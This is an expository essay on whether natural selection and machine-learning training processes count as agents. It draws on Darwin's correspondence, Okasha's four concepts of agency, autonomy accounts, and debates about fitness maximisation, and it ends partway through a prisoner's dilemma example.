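# Agency in Natural Selection and Learning Algorithms

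## The two processes and the question about them

Natural selection is the process that Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed in 1858 to explain how living things come to fit their surroundings. Machine learning is a branch of computing in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself in response to data, without a programmer specifying how to do the task. Both produce things that look planned. The parts of the vertebrate eye work together for seeing, though evolutionary theory explains the eye without a designer. A network trained on the board game Go plays moves that strong players admire and that no engineer wrote down.

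An agent, very roughly, is something that acts rather than something that things merely happen to. Biologists say that selection "chooses" the faster wolf, and engineers say that a network "wants" reward. Most would call this shorthand if pressed, but it is harder to say what the shorthand stands for, and whether anything in either process is an agent in an exact sense.

One difficulty is that "agent" has several meanings. In the Big Biology interview *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, the philosopher of science Samir Okasha separates four concepts of an agent, which range from anything that does something to a being that acts on goals represented in its mind. He also doubts that the word appears in the index of any biology textbook, and so asks why philosophers of biology should need it. The other difficulty is that people who argue about agency in evolution or in machine learning are often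 talking about different things.

### Natural selection

Natural selection is change in a population that results when heritable differences among its members affect how many offspring they leave. The standard statement of its conditions comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin, whose 1978 version appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*:

- **Variation:** individuals within a species differ in body and behaviour.
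- **Heredity:** offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals.
- **Differences in reproduction:** different variants leave different numbers of offspring, at once or in later generations.

Darwin gave the example of a wolf population in which those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and so starve less often. Some invented numbers show the conditions at work. Suppose there are a hundred wolves, ten of them long-legged, and each pup has one parent and copies its legs. If every long-legged wolf leaves three pups and every other wolf leaves two, the next generation has 30 long-legged wolves among 210, or about 14 per cent. A generation later the share is 20 per cent. If all the wolves had the same legs, there would be no variant to spread. If pups did not take after their parents, the extra pups of the long-legged wolves would be no more likely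 than other pups to have long legs. If every wolf left two pups, the share would stay at ten per cent.

Lewontin's conditions are a good guide, though philosophers have found gaps in them. Heredity and unequal reproduction can both hold while nothing changes. For example, some long-legged wolves might have many pups that do not take after them, while others have few pups that do. Okasha therefore replaces the two conditions with a single one, that parents who leave more offspring must tend to have offspring with more of the trait. In statistical terms, the covariance between a parent's number of offspring and the average character of those offspring must be positive. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out that a population can also evolve without meeting Lewontin's conditions, as when two variants leave equal numbers of offspring but one breeds twice as fast.

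Selection can also hold a population steady. Darwin used his theory to explain why some plant species keep two or three forms of flower indefinitely, an arrangement he thought promoted crossing between plants. A definition of selection in terms of change therefore covers the central case but leaves some others borderline.

None of these repairs adds anything that chooses. Wolves hunt, starve and breed, and this determines the proportions of long-legged and short-legged wolves in the next generation without anything having to compare the two.

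### Learning algorithms

A learning algorithm is a rule that changes a system's adjustable settings in response to data, error or reward. In a neural network, the kind of program behind most current systems, these settings are numbers called weights, which determine how strongly each signal in the network affects the next.

One update step is easiest to follow with a single weight. Suppose that a system predicts by multiplying its input by a weight *w*, and that *w* is 2. Given the input 3, it outputs 6. The correct answer is 9, so the output falls short by 3, and a common measure of error, the square of the gap, comes to 9. Calculus gives the slope of this error as *w* changes:

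2 × 3 × (6 − 9) = −18

The negative slope means that a slightly larger *w* would give a smaller error. The algorithm therefore moves *w* against the slope by a small fraction of it, say one hundredth, from 2 to 2.18. The system now outputs 6.54 for the same input, and the squared error drops from 9 to about 6.05. Engineers call this rule gradient descent. Training a large network applies it to billions of weights at once and repeats it over many examples. The algorithm computes each step from the slope at the current weights, without predicting where later steps will lead.

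A supervised learning system learns from examples labeled with the right answer. The error is the distance between the system's answer and the right one.

In reinforcement learning, the system acts without being given the right answer. Each result gets a numerical score, called the reward, and the algorithm changes the settings so that actions that led to higher reward become more likely.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The training algorithm uses the reward mainly to calculate changes to the network's weights, and in many set-ups the network never receives the reward as an input. It is still easy to describe the program as "wanting" high scores, because after thousands of these adjustments it may pursue them as steadily as a rat pursues food.

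The training process is the repeated application of a learning algorithm, together with its data or environment and its measure of success. The trained system is the result, such as a network that chooses moves or writes text.

### Six candidates for agency

"Is evolution an agent?" and "Is the AI an agent?" each cover at least three questions, because each field has three things that might be the agent.

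| Candidate | What it is | A sentence that treats it as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Process of selection | The repeated cycle of variation, heredity and unequal reproduction | "Selection chose longer legs." |
| Evolving population or lineage | The wolves taken together, across generations | "The species found a way to catch faster prey." |
| Organism | A single wolf or cactus | "The cactus protects itself." |
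| Update rule | The formula that turns error or reward into new settings | "Gradient descent looks for the lowest error." |
| Training process | The formula in repeated use, with its data and its measure of success | "Training taught the network to bluff." |
| Trained system | The network that results | "The network wants to win." |

An answer for one row does not answer the question for the others. Showing that gradient descent has no goals does not show that the network it trains has none, just as the mindlessness of natural selection is no evidence that wolves are mindless. A clever network is also not proof that its training was clever.

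The two halves of the table also do not match row for row. A population changes because some members die and others replace them, whereas a network usually persists through training while its weights change, so it resembles a lineage in one respect and a single animal in another. Natural selection also has no counterpart to the engineers who pick a network's training data and decide what counts as success, and nobody disputes that engineers are agents. In this respect training is closer to breeding pigeons and racehorses than to natural selection, and the language of choosing came from breeding.

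### How selection came to sound like a chooser

Darwin took the word "selection" from animal breeders, who pick out the individuals they like and breed from those. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Natural Selection*, he sent an outline of his theory to the Harvard botanist Asa Gray in September 1857, before he had published it. The outline described an "unerring power at work", and Gray objected that the term "selection" made the process an agent. Darwin answered that he used the term much as a geologist uses "denudation", the wearing away of land. He used "selection" to mean the tendency of slight useful variations to survive in the struggle for life, together with the tendency of offspring to inherit them. He told Gray he needed the short term because otherwise he would have to write all that out every time.

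*On the Origin of Species* (1859) did little to ease the worry. In its best-known passage on the subject, Darwin described natural selection as "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation in the world, rejecting the bad and preserving the good. He introduced this description with "It may be said" in the first edition, and changed that to "It may metaphorically be said" in the second edition in 1860.

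By the third edition of *On the Origin of Species*, in 1861, Darwin had added a defence of the term "natural selection". He conceded that it was a misnomer if taken literally, but asked who objects when chemists speak of the "elective affinities" of the elements or when an author describes gravity "as ruling the movements of the planets". He meant by Nature only the combined action and product of many natural laws. He had already used the comparison with gravity in a letter to the geologist Charles Lyell.

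Wallace was not satisfied, and his letter to Darwin of 2 July 1866 begins with the "utter inability" of many intelligent people to see that selection works by itself. He gave two new examples: an anonymous reviewer who thought that natural selection needed an intelligent chooser to watch over it, and the French philosopher Paul Janet, who held that it could not work without thought and direction. Wallace blamed the term "natural selection", the constant comparison with breeders and Darwin's habit of personifying Nature, which he admitted sharing. The correspondence's editors point out that some of the phrases he complained of are not in the *Origin*. Wallace proposed using "survival of the fittest" instead, a phrase the philosopher Herbert Spencer had coined in 1864. He thought this was more accurate as well as safer, since Nature "does not so much select special variations, as exterminate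 the most unfavourable ones".

Darwin replied to Wallace three days later, on 5 July 1866. He granted the advantages of Spencer's phrase but objected that "survival of the fittest" cannot serve as a noun that governs a verb. One can write that natural selection preserves a variation, but hardly that the survival of the fittest preserves it. He also thought "natural selection" was too widely used to give up, and expected the objections to fade as readers grew used to it. He eventually kept both terms, and from the fifth edition the heading of the chapter on natural selection included Spencer's phrase as an alternative, as the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Survival of the fittest* recounts. Wallace went through his own copy of the first edition, crossing out "natural selection" and pencilling in "survival of the fittest".

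The comparison with gravity holds insofar as Darwin could replace the metaphor with a literal description whenever someone asked, as he had done for Gray, so the mechanism does not depend on the metaphor. But nobody describes gravity as working for the good of the planets, and Darwin did write that selection works at the improvement of each living thing. The physician Henry Holland identified "working for the good of each being" as one of the phrases that caused the confusion. Saying that gravity rules the planets now suggests only a regular effect, but working for someone's good suggests a purpose, which Janet and the reviewer thought the theory had either assumed without admitting it or left out.

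### Treating organisms as agents and treating selection as one

Darwin's defence of 1861 answered two complaints. Some critics thought that "selection" implied conscious choice by the animals that change, and others thought that it made selection itself an active power. Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) labels both ideas. According to Robert A. Wilson's review, also titled *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, type 1 agential thinking treats the products of selection, usually organisms, as agents, while type 2 treats selection itself as an agent. Okasha defends type 1 in many cases and thinks that type 2 generally leads to confusion.

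Type 1 thinking treats the reason a trait evolved as the organism's own goal. Biologists may say that a cactus grows spines "in order to" keep off animals that would eat it, or that a female rat kills her injured young because she "knows" they will not survive and does not "want" to waste resources on them. The rat may know nothing of the kind; this is an evolutionary explanation in psychological words. Philosophers call this as-if agency, meaning that it is useful to describe the organism as an agent without claiming that it really is one. According to a summary of Okasha's 2023 paper *Concepts of agency in biology*, the idea can extend to genes and groups but does not usually cover the evolutionary process itself.

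Okasha requires unity of purpose for type 1 thinking: the organism's traits must have evolved for their contribution to one overall goal, its fitness. Some flowering plants do not meet this condition. They grow stamens, the organs that make pollen, but produce no pollen because genes in their mitochondria (the cell's energy-producing parts) block it. Those genes pass only through the female line, so pollen does not help spread them. As Okasha told Big Biology, the question of what the whole plant is "trying" to do has no clear answer, whereas the behaviour makes sense as a goal of the mitochondrial genes. Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees, in both people and plants, and that one could equally say the plant tolerates its sterility. His objection makes it harder to say exactly when type 1 thinking must shift from the organism to the gene, but it does not affect the distinction between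 an organism and the process that produced it.

Okasha has a more specific objection to type 2 thinking. The image of a chooser fits the simplest kind of selection, in which the environment stays fixed, the best variant spreads and average fitness climbs to a maximum. People then take that case as typical, although its assumptions almost never hold in nature. For example, if each of two variants does better when it is rare, the population may settle at an even mixture, with no "best" variant to choose.

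Not everyone thinks that agential language does much harm. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, recounts a dispute in which Godfrey-Smith called it a trap and the philosopher Daniel Dennett replied that he had looked in Godfrey-Smith's book for biologists misled by such language and found none. Okasha's charge only partly answers Dennett, because Okasha accepts that experts know the simple case is special. He thinks the error misleads people who know a little about evolution. Veit, in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (2021), sides with Okasha on type 2 thinking but allows that it may help learners, and notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it.

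Okasha drew his distinction for biology, but it also applies to machine learning. Saying that a network wants to win treats a product as an agent, and saying that gradient descent looks for the lowest error treats a process as one. The first question is whether either process, or anything it produces, meets the criteria for being an agent. Some candidates may fail the stricter criteria and still behave just as an agent would, so the second question is whether behaving like an agent is enough to be one. Dennett, who likes to call natural selection "Mother Nature", has done the most to keep that possibility under discussion. The third question is whether a well-designed wing or an original move at Go shows creative agency in whatever produced it.

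## What makes something an agent

Okasha's four concepts of an agent differ in how much they require. Moss (2024) notes in *Concepts of Agency* that the weakest requires only an inner source of movement, while the more demanding ones add standards of success and failure. Two further accounts, one based on autonomy and one by the philosopher Tyler Burge, are meant to capture something the four leave out. A thermostat, a bacterium, a heart, a species and a person make good test cases, because which of them count as agents depends on the criterion.

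### Minimal agency

A minimal agent is anything that does something, as opposed to having something done to it. The philosopher Fred Dretske drew this distinction in 1988 with the example of a captive rat. When the rat moves its paw towards a lever to get food, the movement is the rat's behaviour. When a scientist takes hold of the paw and moves it, the paw may follow the same path, but the rat has done nothing. The difference is in the immediate cause of the movement, which is the rat's own nerves and muscles in the first case and the scientist's hand in the second. Dretske used the distinction to explain what behaviour is, and Okasha turned it into a concept of agency.

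Many things pass this test. Hearts beat, cells divide, bacteria swim and insect colonies swarm, all because of causes inside them. Machines pass too. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends as it cools and closes a switch. The cold room also plays a part, but Okasha allows that outside factors may be necessary background conditions.

*Biological agency* (DiFrisco and Gawne, 2025), a critique of the idea that all organisms are agents, gives the example of a moon that heats up as its planet's gravity squeezes it. How much it heats depends partly on what its interior is made of, yet nobody thinks the moon is pursuing anything. So an internal cause is a very weak sign of agency in any richer sense.

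A species fails even this test. Okasha argues that extinction and speciation happen to a species, although biologists write that a species "goes" extinct or "produces" a daughter species as if it were acting. A species goes extinct when all its members die, and a new one forms when a population splits into two lineages that then diverge. The dodos fed, nested and raised their young, but the species did nothing further when the last of them died.

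Even when a species dies out from an internal cause, such as eating all its food, the individual animals do the eating, and the extinction is only their deaths taken together, not something the species does. This cannot be only because a species has many members, since Okasha counts swarming as something an insect colony does. The difference is probably that the insects in a swarm coordinate their movements, while the members of a species mostly live and die without such coordination.

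### Intelligent agency

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook on artificial intelligence defines an agent as anything that senses its environment and acts on it. Okasha similarly defines an intelligent agent as anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. Such an agent need not be clever. A thermostat qualifies because it registers the temperature and turns the heating on or off.

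The simplest kind is a reflex agent, whose behaviour depends only on what it senses at that moment. It can be completely described by a list of rules, such as switching the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. More elaborate intelligent agents learn from experience, or search through possible actions for one that will reach a goal. Their behaviour is directed at the goal, but they don't need a mental picture of it.

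Almost every organism is an intelligent agent. A plant grows towards the light, an insect follows a scent trail, and a bird migrates when the weather turns cold. Many parts of organisms also qualify. Single cells respond to chemical signals, and the immune system responds to infection. Even a heart arguably qualifies, since its muscle contracts more strongly when more blood fills it.

### Rational agency

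Economists define a rational agent as one whose choices maximise its utility, a number representing how much it prefers each option. They infer this number from the agent's choices, so it need not correspond to anything inside the agent.

The main condition in the simplest case is transitivity: an agent that chooses A over B, and B over C, must also choose A over C. Suppose that a bird always takes fruit over seeds and seeds over leaves. If it also takes fruit over leaves, we can assign 3 to fruit, 2 to seeds and 1 to leaves, and the bird always takes the option with the higher number. These numbers are a utility function, written *u*. If the bird instead takes leaves over fruit, the numbers would have to satisfy

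*u*(fruit) > *u*(seeds) > *u*(leaves) > *u*(fruit)

which is impossible, because no number is greater than itself. The bird that passes the test behaves as if it were maximising *u*, whether or not it calculates anything. Only the order of the numbers matters here, so 30, 7 and 1 would do just as well.

Because the definition leaves out psychology, researchers can apply it to animals. They have tested whether the choices of rats, pigeons and even insects satisfy conditions such as transitivity. What counts as a choice is less clear. Okasha thinks that many animals with simple nervous systems make choices, as when a butterfly picks the plant on which it lays its eggs. Some researchers would extend this to organisms without nervous systems. We could describe a thermostat as preferring 20 degrees to every other temperature, but this would add nothing to what we already know from its two rules.

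Rational agency, in the sense of having consistent preferences, doesn't fit neatly halfway between a thermostat and a person. An insect with consistent preferences has it, while a person who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea lacks it, even if they think carefully before every drink.

### Intentional agency

By "agent", most philosophers of action mean an intentional agent, one whose behaviour is caused in the right way by its beliefs, desires and intentions. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, gives the example of Fred, who goes to the fridge to get a soft drink. On the usual account, Fred's desire for a drink and his belief that there is one in the fridge together cause him to walk there. Other philosophers accept that his goal explains the walk but deny that this explanation is causal.

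The words "in the right way" rule out accidents. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do it by letting go. The thought so unnerves him that he loses his grip. His belief and desire have caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he has not acted on them. Philosophers have found it hard to say in general how this differs from letting go on purpose.

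A bacterium that swims towards oxygen is not an intentional agent. It does not believe that there is oxygen ahead, and its chemistry explains its movement. Whether animals are intentional agents is much more disputed. Davidson argued that they lack the necessary mental states because they have no language, while some researchers think that intentional agency is common among vertebrates.

Philosophers have usually started with human intentional action and then extended their accounts to other cases. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that this makes it difficult to give a positive account of simpler kinds of agency. If beliefs and desires separate acting from merely moving, we can say only that a bacterium lacks them. This doesn't explain how a bacterium that swims differs from one that drifts with the current.

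In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?*, DiFrisco says that "agency" gets its meaning from how people talk about one another, in terms of intentions, freedom and deliberation, and that it is unclear how to use the word where those ideas do not apply. He may be right about where the word comes from, but biologists still need some way to describe what a bacterium does when it swims, whether or not they call it agency.

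### Autonomy

Okasha asks which of his concepts of agency best fits the claim that organisms really are agents, in a way that sets them apart from organs and species. He thinks the intelligent agent comes closest. But cells and immune systems also sense and respond, so those abilities cannot be what distinguishes a whole organism. He suggests the missing element is autonomy.

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde defined agency as an autonomous organisation that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. Their definition has three requirements.

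An agent must be an individual that sets its own boundary. A bacterium's chemistry makes and repairs the membrane that holds it together, whereas nothing in a stone maintains the stone's edge. Fulda explains in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that the parts of a system like the bacterium depend on one another and together produce and maintain the whole.

An agent must also be the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. The agent and its surroundings affect each other, but the agent regulates how this happens. For example, longer days in spring can trigger birds to migrate, but the birds supply the energy and the steering.

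Finally, an agent must have its own norms, meaning standards by which its behaviour can go well or badly for it. A bacterium that swims into poison may die, so swimming there is a mistake by the bacterium's own standard rather than one supplied by an observer.

A thermostat fails all three requirements. A factory made its casing, the temperature of the room drives its switching, and the householder decides what temperature is right. If the room gets too cold, the thermostat has failed by the householder's standard, but its own survival is not threatened. Fulda therefore calls the goals of thermostats and guided missiles derivative and those of organisms intrinsic. A heart fails because it depends on the rest of the body to keep it going, and because its beating is judged a success by what it does for the body. However, the definition does not require life, so an artificial system that maintained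 itself could qualify.

One objection is that self-maintenance does not make behaviour an organism's own. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* compares an organism whose responses evolution has already fixed to a robot lawnmower. Both pursue goals flexibly, but on this view neither causes its own behaviour, because something else designed the rules it follows. The paper proposes instead that an organism shows agency when its inherited goals leave open what it should do and it decides for itself, as when an animal weighs up several possible mates.

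The objection confuses where a rule came from with what carries it out now. Okasha points out that calling organisms agents is a claim about what they do now, so it would still hold if someone had made them in a laboratory. On the autonomy account, the lawnmower lacks agency because it does not build and maintain itself, regardless of who wrote its program.

Fulda worries instead that if a description of the parts and their interactions explains everything a bacterium does, its goals seem to have nothing left to explain. He contrasts this kind of explanation with an account by the philosopher Denis Walsh, which looks at behaviour. A cheetah chasing a gazelle would follow it whether it jumped left or right. The goal of catching the gazelle explains this pattern, whatever mechanism produces it. Fulda proposes using the pattern to identify agents and using their self-maintaining organisation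 to explain how they work.

Patterns of this kind are more common than goals, though. DiFrisco and Gawne observe that many living things tend to stay near the ground, and that animals reliably die from many different starting points. Nobody concludes that death is an animal's goal. The cheetah is a clear case partly because we already know that cheetahs eat gazelles, so behaviour alone may not tell us what a less familiar organism is trying to do.

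### Burge's primitive agency

Burge wanted a notion of agency that applies to whole organisms, even single-celled ones, but not to their parts. He thought that requiring beliefs and intentions made action too intellectual. Pollon quotes his description of primitive agency as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism, issuing from the individual's central behavioral capacities". Burge offered this as a guide, not a definition, and relied mainly on examples such as eating, swimming and mating.

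One example is the paramecium, a single-celled organism that lives in water. When it eats, it turns its body so that the opening of its gullet faces the food. Burge attributes this turning to the whole paramecium, but the widening of the gullet to only a part of it. The movement of proteins through its membrane does not involve the organism as a whole.

Burge also excludes much of what larger animals do. He excludes muscle spasms and the small jumps of the eyes because they belong to parts of the animal rather than to the whole. Shivering, coughing and sneezing are behaviour of the whole animal, and useful to it, but he does not normally count them as actions because they do not come from its central capacities. A cough can be an action if someone does it to attract attention.

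Pollon objects that Burge's account depends on the word "central", which Burge never makes precise. Burge says that in larger animals it roughly matches what the central nervous system controls. But the brain also regulates shivering, and a paramecium has no nervous system. Pollon tries several biological readings, including one based on the cell nucleus, and concludes that they count all behaviour as action. He argues that adjusting the account to fit Burge's examples makes it rely on mental representation, which Burge wanted to do without.

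Burge's defenders could say that he has identified a real kind of agency and that biology will fill in the details. Pollon replies that the account would then be trivial, because no discovery could count against it. This is a little harsh, since scientists often start with clear examples of a kind and define it exactly later. But without those details, Burge's account cannot yet settle a difficult case.

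Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. He counts an organism as an agent if it moves through its environment towards the place that best balances its competing needs. His examples are a single-celled alga and the water flea *Daphnia*, which moves up and down in the water each day.

### The five cases compared

| | Minimal | Intelligent | Rational | Intentional | Autonomy | Burge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
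| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Only trivially | No | No | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Heart | Yes | Weakly | No | No | No | No |
| Species | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Roughly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requires consciousness? | No | No | No | Disputed | No | No |

A bacterium may not count as an agent on Burge's account. He clearly includes paramecia and amoebae, but these are much more complex cells, and Okasha reads him as excluding bacteria. The entry for the species assumes that its members do not act together the way a colony does.

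The minimal and intelligent criteria don't distinguish the thermostat from the bacterium, but the autonomy criterion does. Someone who finds it natural to call a bacterium an agent but absurd to call a thermostat one is probably relying on something like the idea that the bacterium has a stake in what happens to it.

Only the intentional criterion raises the question of consciousness, because it requires beliefs and desires. People often act on beliefs they are not thinking about, as when a driver changes gear while planning dinner, but philosophers dispute whether something with no conscious experience at all could have beliefs. The other criteria can be met without any experience. Fulda, for example, argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack a thinking agent's open-ended responsiveness to reasons, and that their kind of agency does not presuppose cognition.

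### Whether agency explains anything in biology

A thing can meet a criterion for agency even if the concept is not useful to science. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether calling organisms agents explains anything biology could not already explain.

Walsh and the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek argued in 2022 that it does. They define biological agency as a living system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to its conditions. According to Quanta Magazine, they think this concept can fill gaps left by approaches that focus on genes. These gaps concern inheritance, the origin of new traits, and how an organism's traits develop, since the same genes can produce different bodies in different conditions.

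DiFrisco and Gawne reply that biologists can already study all of this. A stem cell's genes do not explain by themselves why it becomes one type of cell and not another, so biologists also include the signals it receives from the surrounding tissue. The result is still an explanation in terms of mechanisms.

DiFrisco and Gawne take the same approach to choice. The bacterium *E. coli* can switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose, using a group of genes that turns on when lactose is present and glucose is scarce. They prefer to describe this as a system with two stable states rather than as a decision, because the first description connects the switch to models that biologists can test. Some chemical mixtures also switch between stable patterns, and DiFrisco and Gawne see no way to call the bacterium an agent on these grounds without calling the mixtures agents too.

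They also doubt that anyone could test the claim that an organism as a whole controls its parts. An experimenter would have to change the whole yeast cell while leaving its parts alone, which is impossible. Similarly, saying that a wound heals because the body pursues the goal of healing gives no way to predict when healing will fail, while knowing the signals involved at least suggests what to check.

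In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that this misunderstands the concept of agency, which is meant to describe something for biology to explain, not to compete with mechanisms. Biologists still use the concept of photosynthesis even though they can explain it in terms of molecules absorbing light. Natural selection may have given foxes the capacity to chase hares, but that does not explain how a fox decides whether a particular hare is worth chasing. A theory of agency would look for what such decisions have in common across organisms.

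Ball also disagrees with DiFrisco and Gawne about a 1944 experiment in which the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of triangles and a circle moving around. Most viewers described the shapes as chasing or bullying one another. DiFrisco and Gawne take this as evidence that people see purposes where there are none. Ball answers that the movements did have a purpose, but it belonged to the psychologists who made the film, and viewers wrongly attributed it to the shapes. He is right about the film, but a biologist studying bacteria still has to worry about a bias toward attributing purpose to the wrong thing.

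Sultan told Quanta Magazine that the critics had misread her. She says the agency she has in mind is the physical outcome of natural processes and involves neither conscious desire nor intention. This answers the charge of mysticism, but neither her reply nor Ball's defence shows that the concept fills the gaps she and her colleagues described. If mechanisms explain agency, then naming it does not yet explain how an organism's traits develop. Okasha similarly suspects that "agency" is very often a fancy synonym for plasticity, the long-familiar ability of organisms to respond differently to different conditions.

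The concept of agency may still be useful as a shortcut. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, but risk leaving things out. No developed theory of biological agency yet lets researchers measure how much of it an organism has. DiFrisco and Gawne direct their critique at the claims of Sultan and her allies and set aside the definitions from economics and artificial intelligence, so the criteria for agency remain intact. A thermostat is an intelligent agent by Okasha's definition, even though an engineer can explain everything it does without calling it an agent.

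## Whether natural selection meets the criteria

Natural selection is an odd candidate for an agent because it is something that happens to a population. Saying that selection chose longer legs is a little like saying that a hunt caught a deer, when the agent was the wolf and the hunt was what the wolf did.

This point is not decisive, because some philosophers think that organisms are processes too. A wolf constantly replaces its matter, so it may have more in common with a flame than with a stone. But the processes in a wolf hold a body together, and when the body moves we can ask whether the cause was inside it. Selection has no body of its own. It consists of the births and deaths of wolves, and it is the population that changes over the generations. The population and the lineage, a series of populations each descended from the one before, are therefore better candidates than the process.

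### Lineages as problem-solvers

Okasha gives extinction and splitting in two as examples of what happens to a species, and in both the species looks passive. Adaptation looks more like behaviour. When doctors use an antibiotic widely, some lineages of bacteria evolve pumps that expel the drug, others evolve enzymes that break it down, and others evolve a change in the molecule the drug attacks. The lineages reach the same result by different routes, much like a cheetah chasing a gazelle.

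The physicist Chris Fields and the biologist Michael Levin treat intelligence as skill in navigating a space. This can be physical space or a space of possible forms, in which each point is a body shape. When a salamander loses a leg, its cells build a series of shapes and stop growing once the leg is complete. An evolving lineage also moves through a space of possible forms, though much more slowly, and it often arrives at forms that work.

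Selection can even correct an imbalance within a population. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, discusses the geneticist Ronald Fisher's explanation of how selection acts on the sex ratio. If a generation of 60 males and 40 females leaves 100 offspring, the average male has about 1.7 offspring and the average female has 2.5, because every offspring has one father and one mother. Parents who produce daughters will therefore have more grandchildren. If daughters take no more resources to raise than sons, an inherited tendency to produce daughters spreads until the numbers are equal. Sober points out that the population's own sex ratio causes this selection, rather than something outside the population such as the weather.

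This is probably the best case for treating a population as an agent, because the cause is internal and the response depends on the population's current state. But nothing in the population detects the proportion of males or acts to restore it. Some parents simply have more grandchildren than others. Prices can similarly balance supply and demand in a market without anyone aiming to balance them.

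The comparison with the salamander has a similar weakness. A salamander's cells exchange signals, and their growth depends on how much of the leg is missing. Bacteria without resistance die from the drug whether resistance is one mutation away or ten, and nothing in the lineage detects how many mutations are needed. Lineages that never evolve a solution die out, so the ones we can study are mostly those that succeeded.

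In *The Ontology of Organismic Agency*, Desmond and Huneman define an agent as something that has a purpose, maximises the realisation of that purpose as its environment changes, and is itself a cause of the result. The last condition excludes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, because they do not count the marble as a cause of the fall in its gravitational energy. A lineage of bacteria is less passive than a marble, since its members grow and divide, but differences in their survival determine how the lineage as a whole changes.

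Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, would allow a lineage to be goal-directed without being much of an agent. They argue that goal-directedness comes from fields, which are larger external structures that steer a thing, as a trail of food chemicals steers a bacterium. The thing's degree of agency depends on how many such structures it contains and how deeply they are layered. An environment full of antibiotic might count as a field that steers a lineage of bacteria, but the layers of control are inside each bacterium.

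### Whether selection tends to maximise fitness

If selection has a goal, the obvious candidate is fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave. Biologists often assume that selection maximises fitness, and the work of Sewall Wright, Fisher and Alan Grafen seems to support this assumption.

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution as movement across an adaptive landscape. Each point on the landscape is a possible genetic make-up of the population, and its height is the population's average fitness. Selection pushes the population uphill until it reaches a peak. This may not be the highest peak, because the population would have to go downhill before it could climb a higher one.

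In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch separates two claims in this picture: that populations move uphill, and that they stop only at peaks. Both are true in simple models with one gene, random mating and fixed fitnesses. But in 1964 P. A. P. Moran constructed a model with two genes in which average fitness falls and the population settles far from any peak. This can happen because offspring inherit new combinations of genes, so a gene that helped a parent can harm a child that carries it alongside different ones.

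Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. For a population with separate generations, a simple version is:

partial change in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

The additive genetic variance measures how much of the variation in fitness comes from the average effects of individual genes. A variance cannot be negative, so neither can the change on the left, and early readers concluded that selection always raises average fitness.

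They had overlooked the importance of "partial". In 1972 the geneticist George Price argued that Fisher meant only the change that would occur if every gene kept the average effect on fitness that it had at the start. In practice these effects often shift as the population changes. Selection can cause such shifts, because making some genes more common can alter the effects of all of them. It is therefore often responsible for the part of the change that the theorem leaves out, which is why Birch refuses to equate the partial change with the contribution of selection.

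The biologist Grafen applies the idea of maximisation to individuals, comparing an organism to an economic agent that chooses, from the bodies and behaviours available to it, whichever gives it the highest fitness. He proves mathematical links between this comparison and changes in gene frequency. For example, if every organism already has the best available form, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on. When organisms differ in fitness, genes associated with higher fitness become more common.

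Grafen's proofs assume that there is no mutation and that an organism's fitness does not depend on how common its type is. Birch argues that even with these assumptions, the proofs do not show that populations settle where every organism has the best form. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and B, and organisms with one of each do best. The sickle-cell gene is like this where malaria is common, because one copy protects against malaria but two copies cause a serious disease. If every organism is AB, they all have the best form, but with random mating we expect the next generation to be a quarter AA, half AB and a quarter BB. Half the population is then worse off, without any mutation or change in the surroundings.

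The biologist Peter Hammerstein is more optimistic, and compares evolution to a streetcar. A population may stop for a while at a point where some organisms are not at their best, until a new mutation removes the genetic obstacle and the population moves on. At the final stop, each organism does as well as it can given what the others do. Birch replies that reaching this stop requires the right mutations to arrive before the environment changes, which theory alone cannot guarantee.

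In *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, Okasha examined Wright's adaptive landscape, Fisher's fundamental theorem and Grafen's formal Darwinism project. Wilson reports that Okasha found no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness, because the models that support it cover only special cases. A biologist who thinks a trait is optimal therefore needs evidence about that trait.

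Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, adds that people tend to confuse four different claims, none of which entails any of the others. The claims differ in whether they are about the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual, and in whether they are about where evolution is heading or where it stops.

### A prisoner's dilemma in a population

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows how selection can lower average fitness even when nothing interferes with selection. Suppose organisms meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or defects. The numbers are how many offspring an organism leaves, depending on what its partner does.

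| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 3 | 0 |
| Defector | 5 | 1 |

Each offspring has one parent and behaves as that parent did. If 90 per cent of the population cooperate, the average scores are:

- **Cooperators:** 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7
- **Defectors:** 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6
- **Whole population:** 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89

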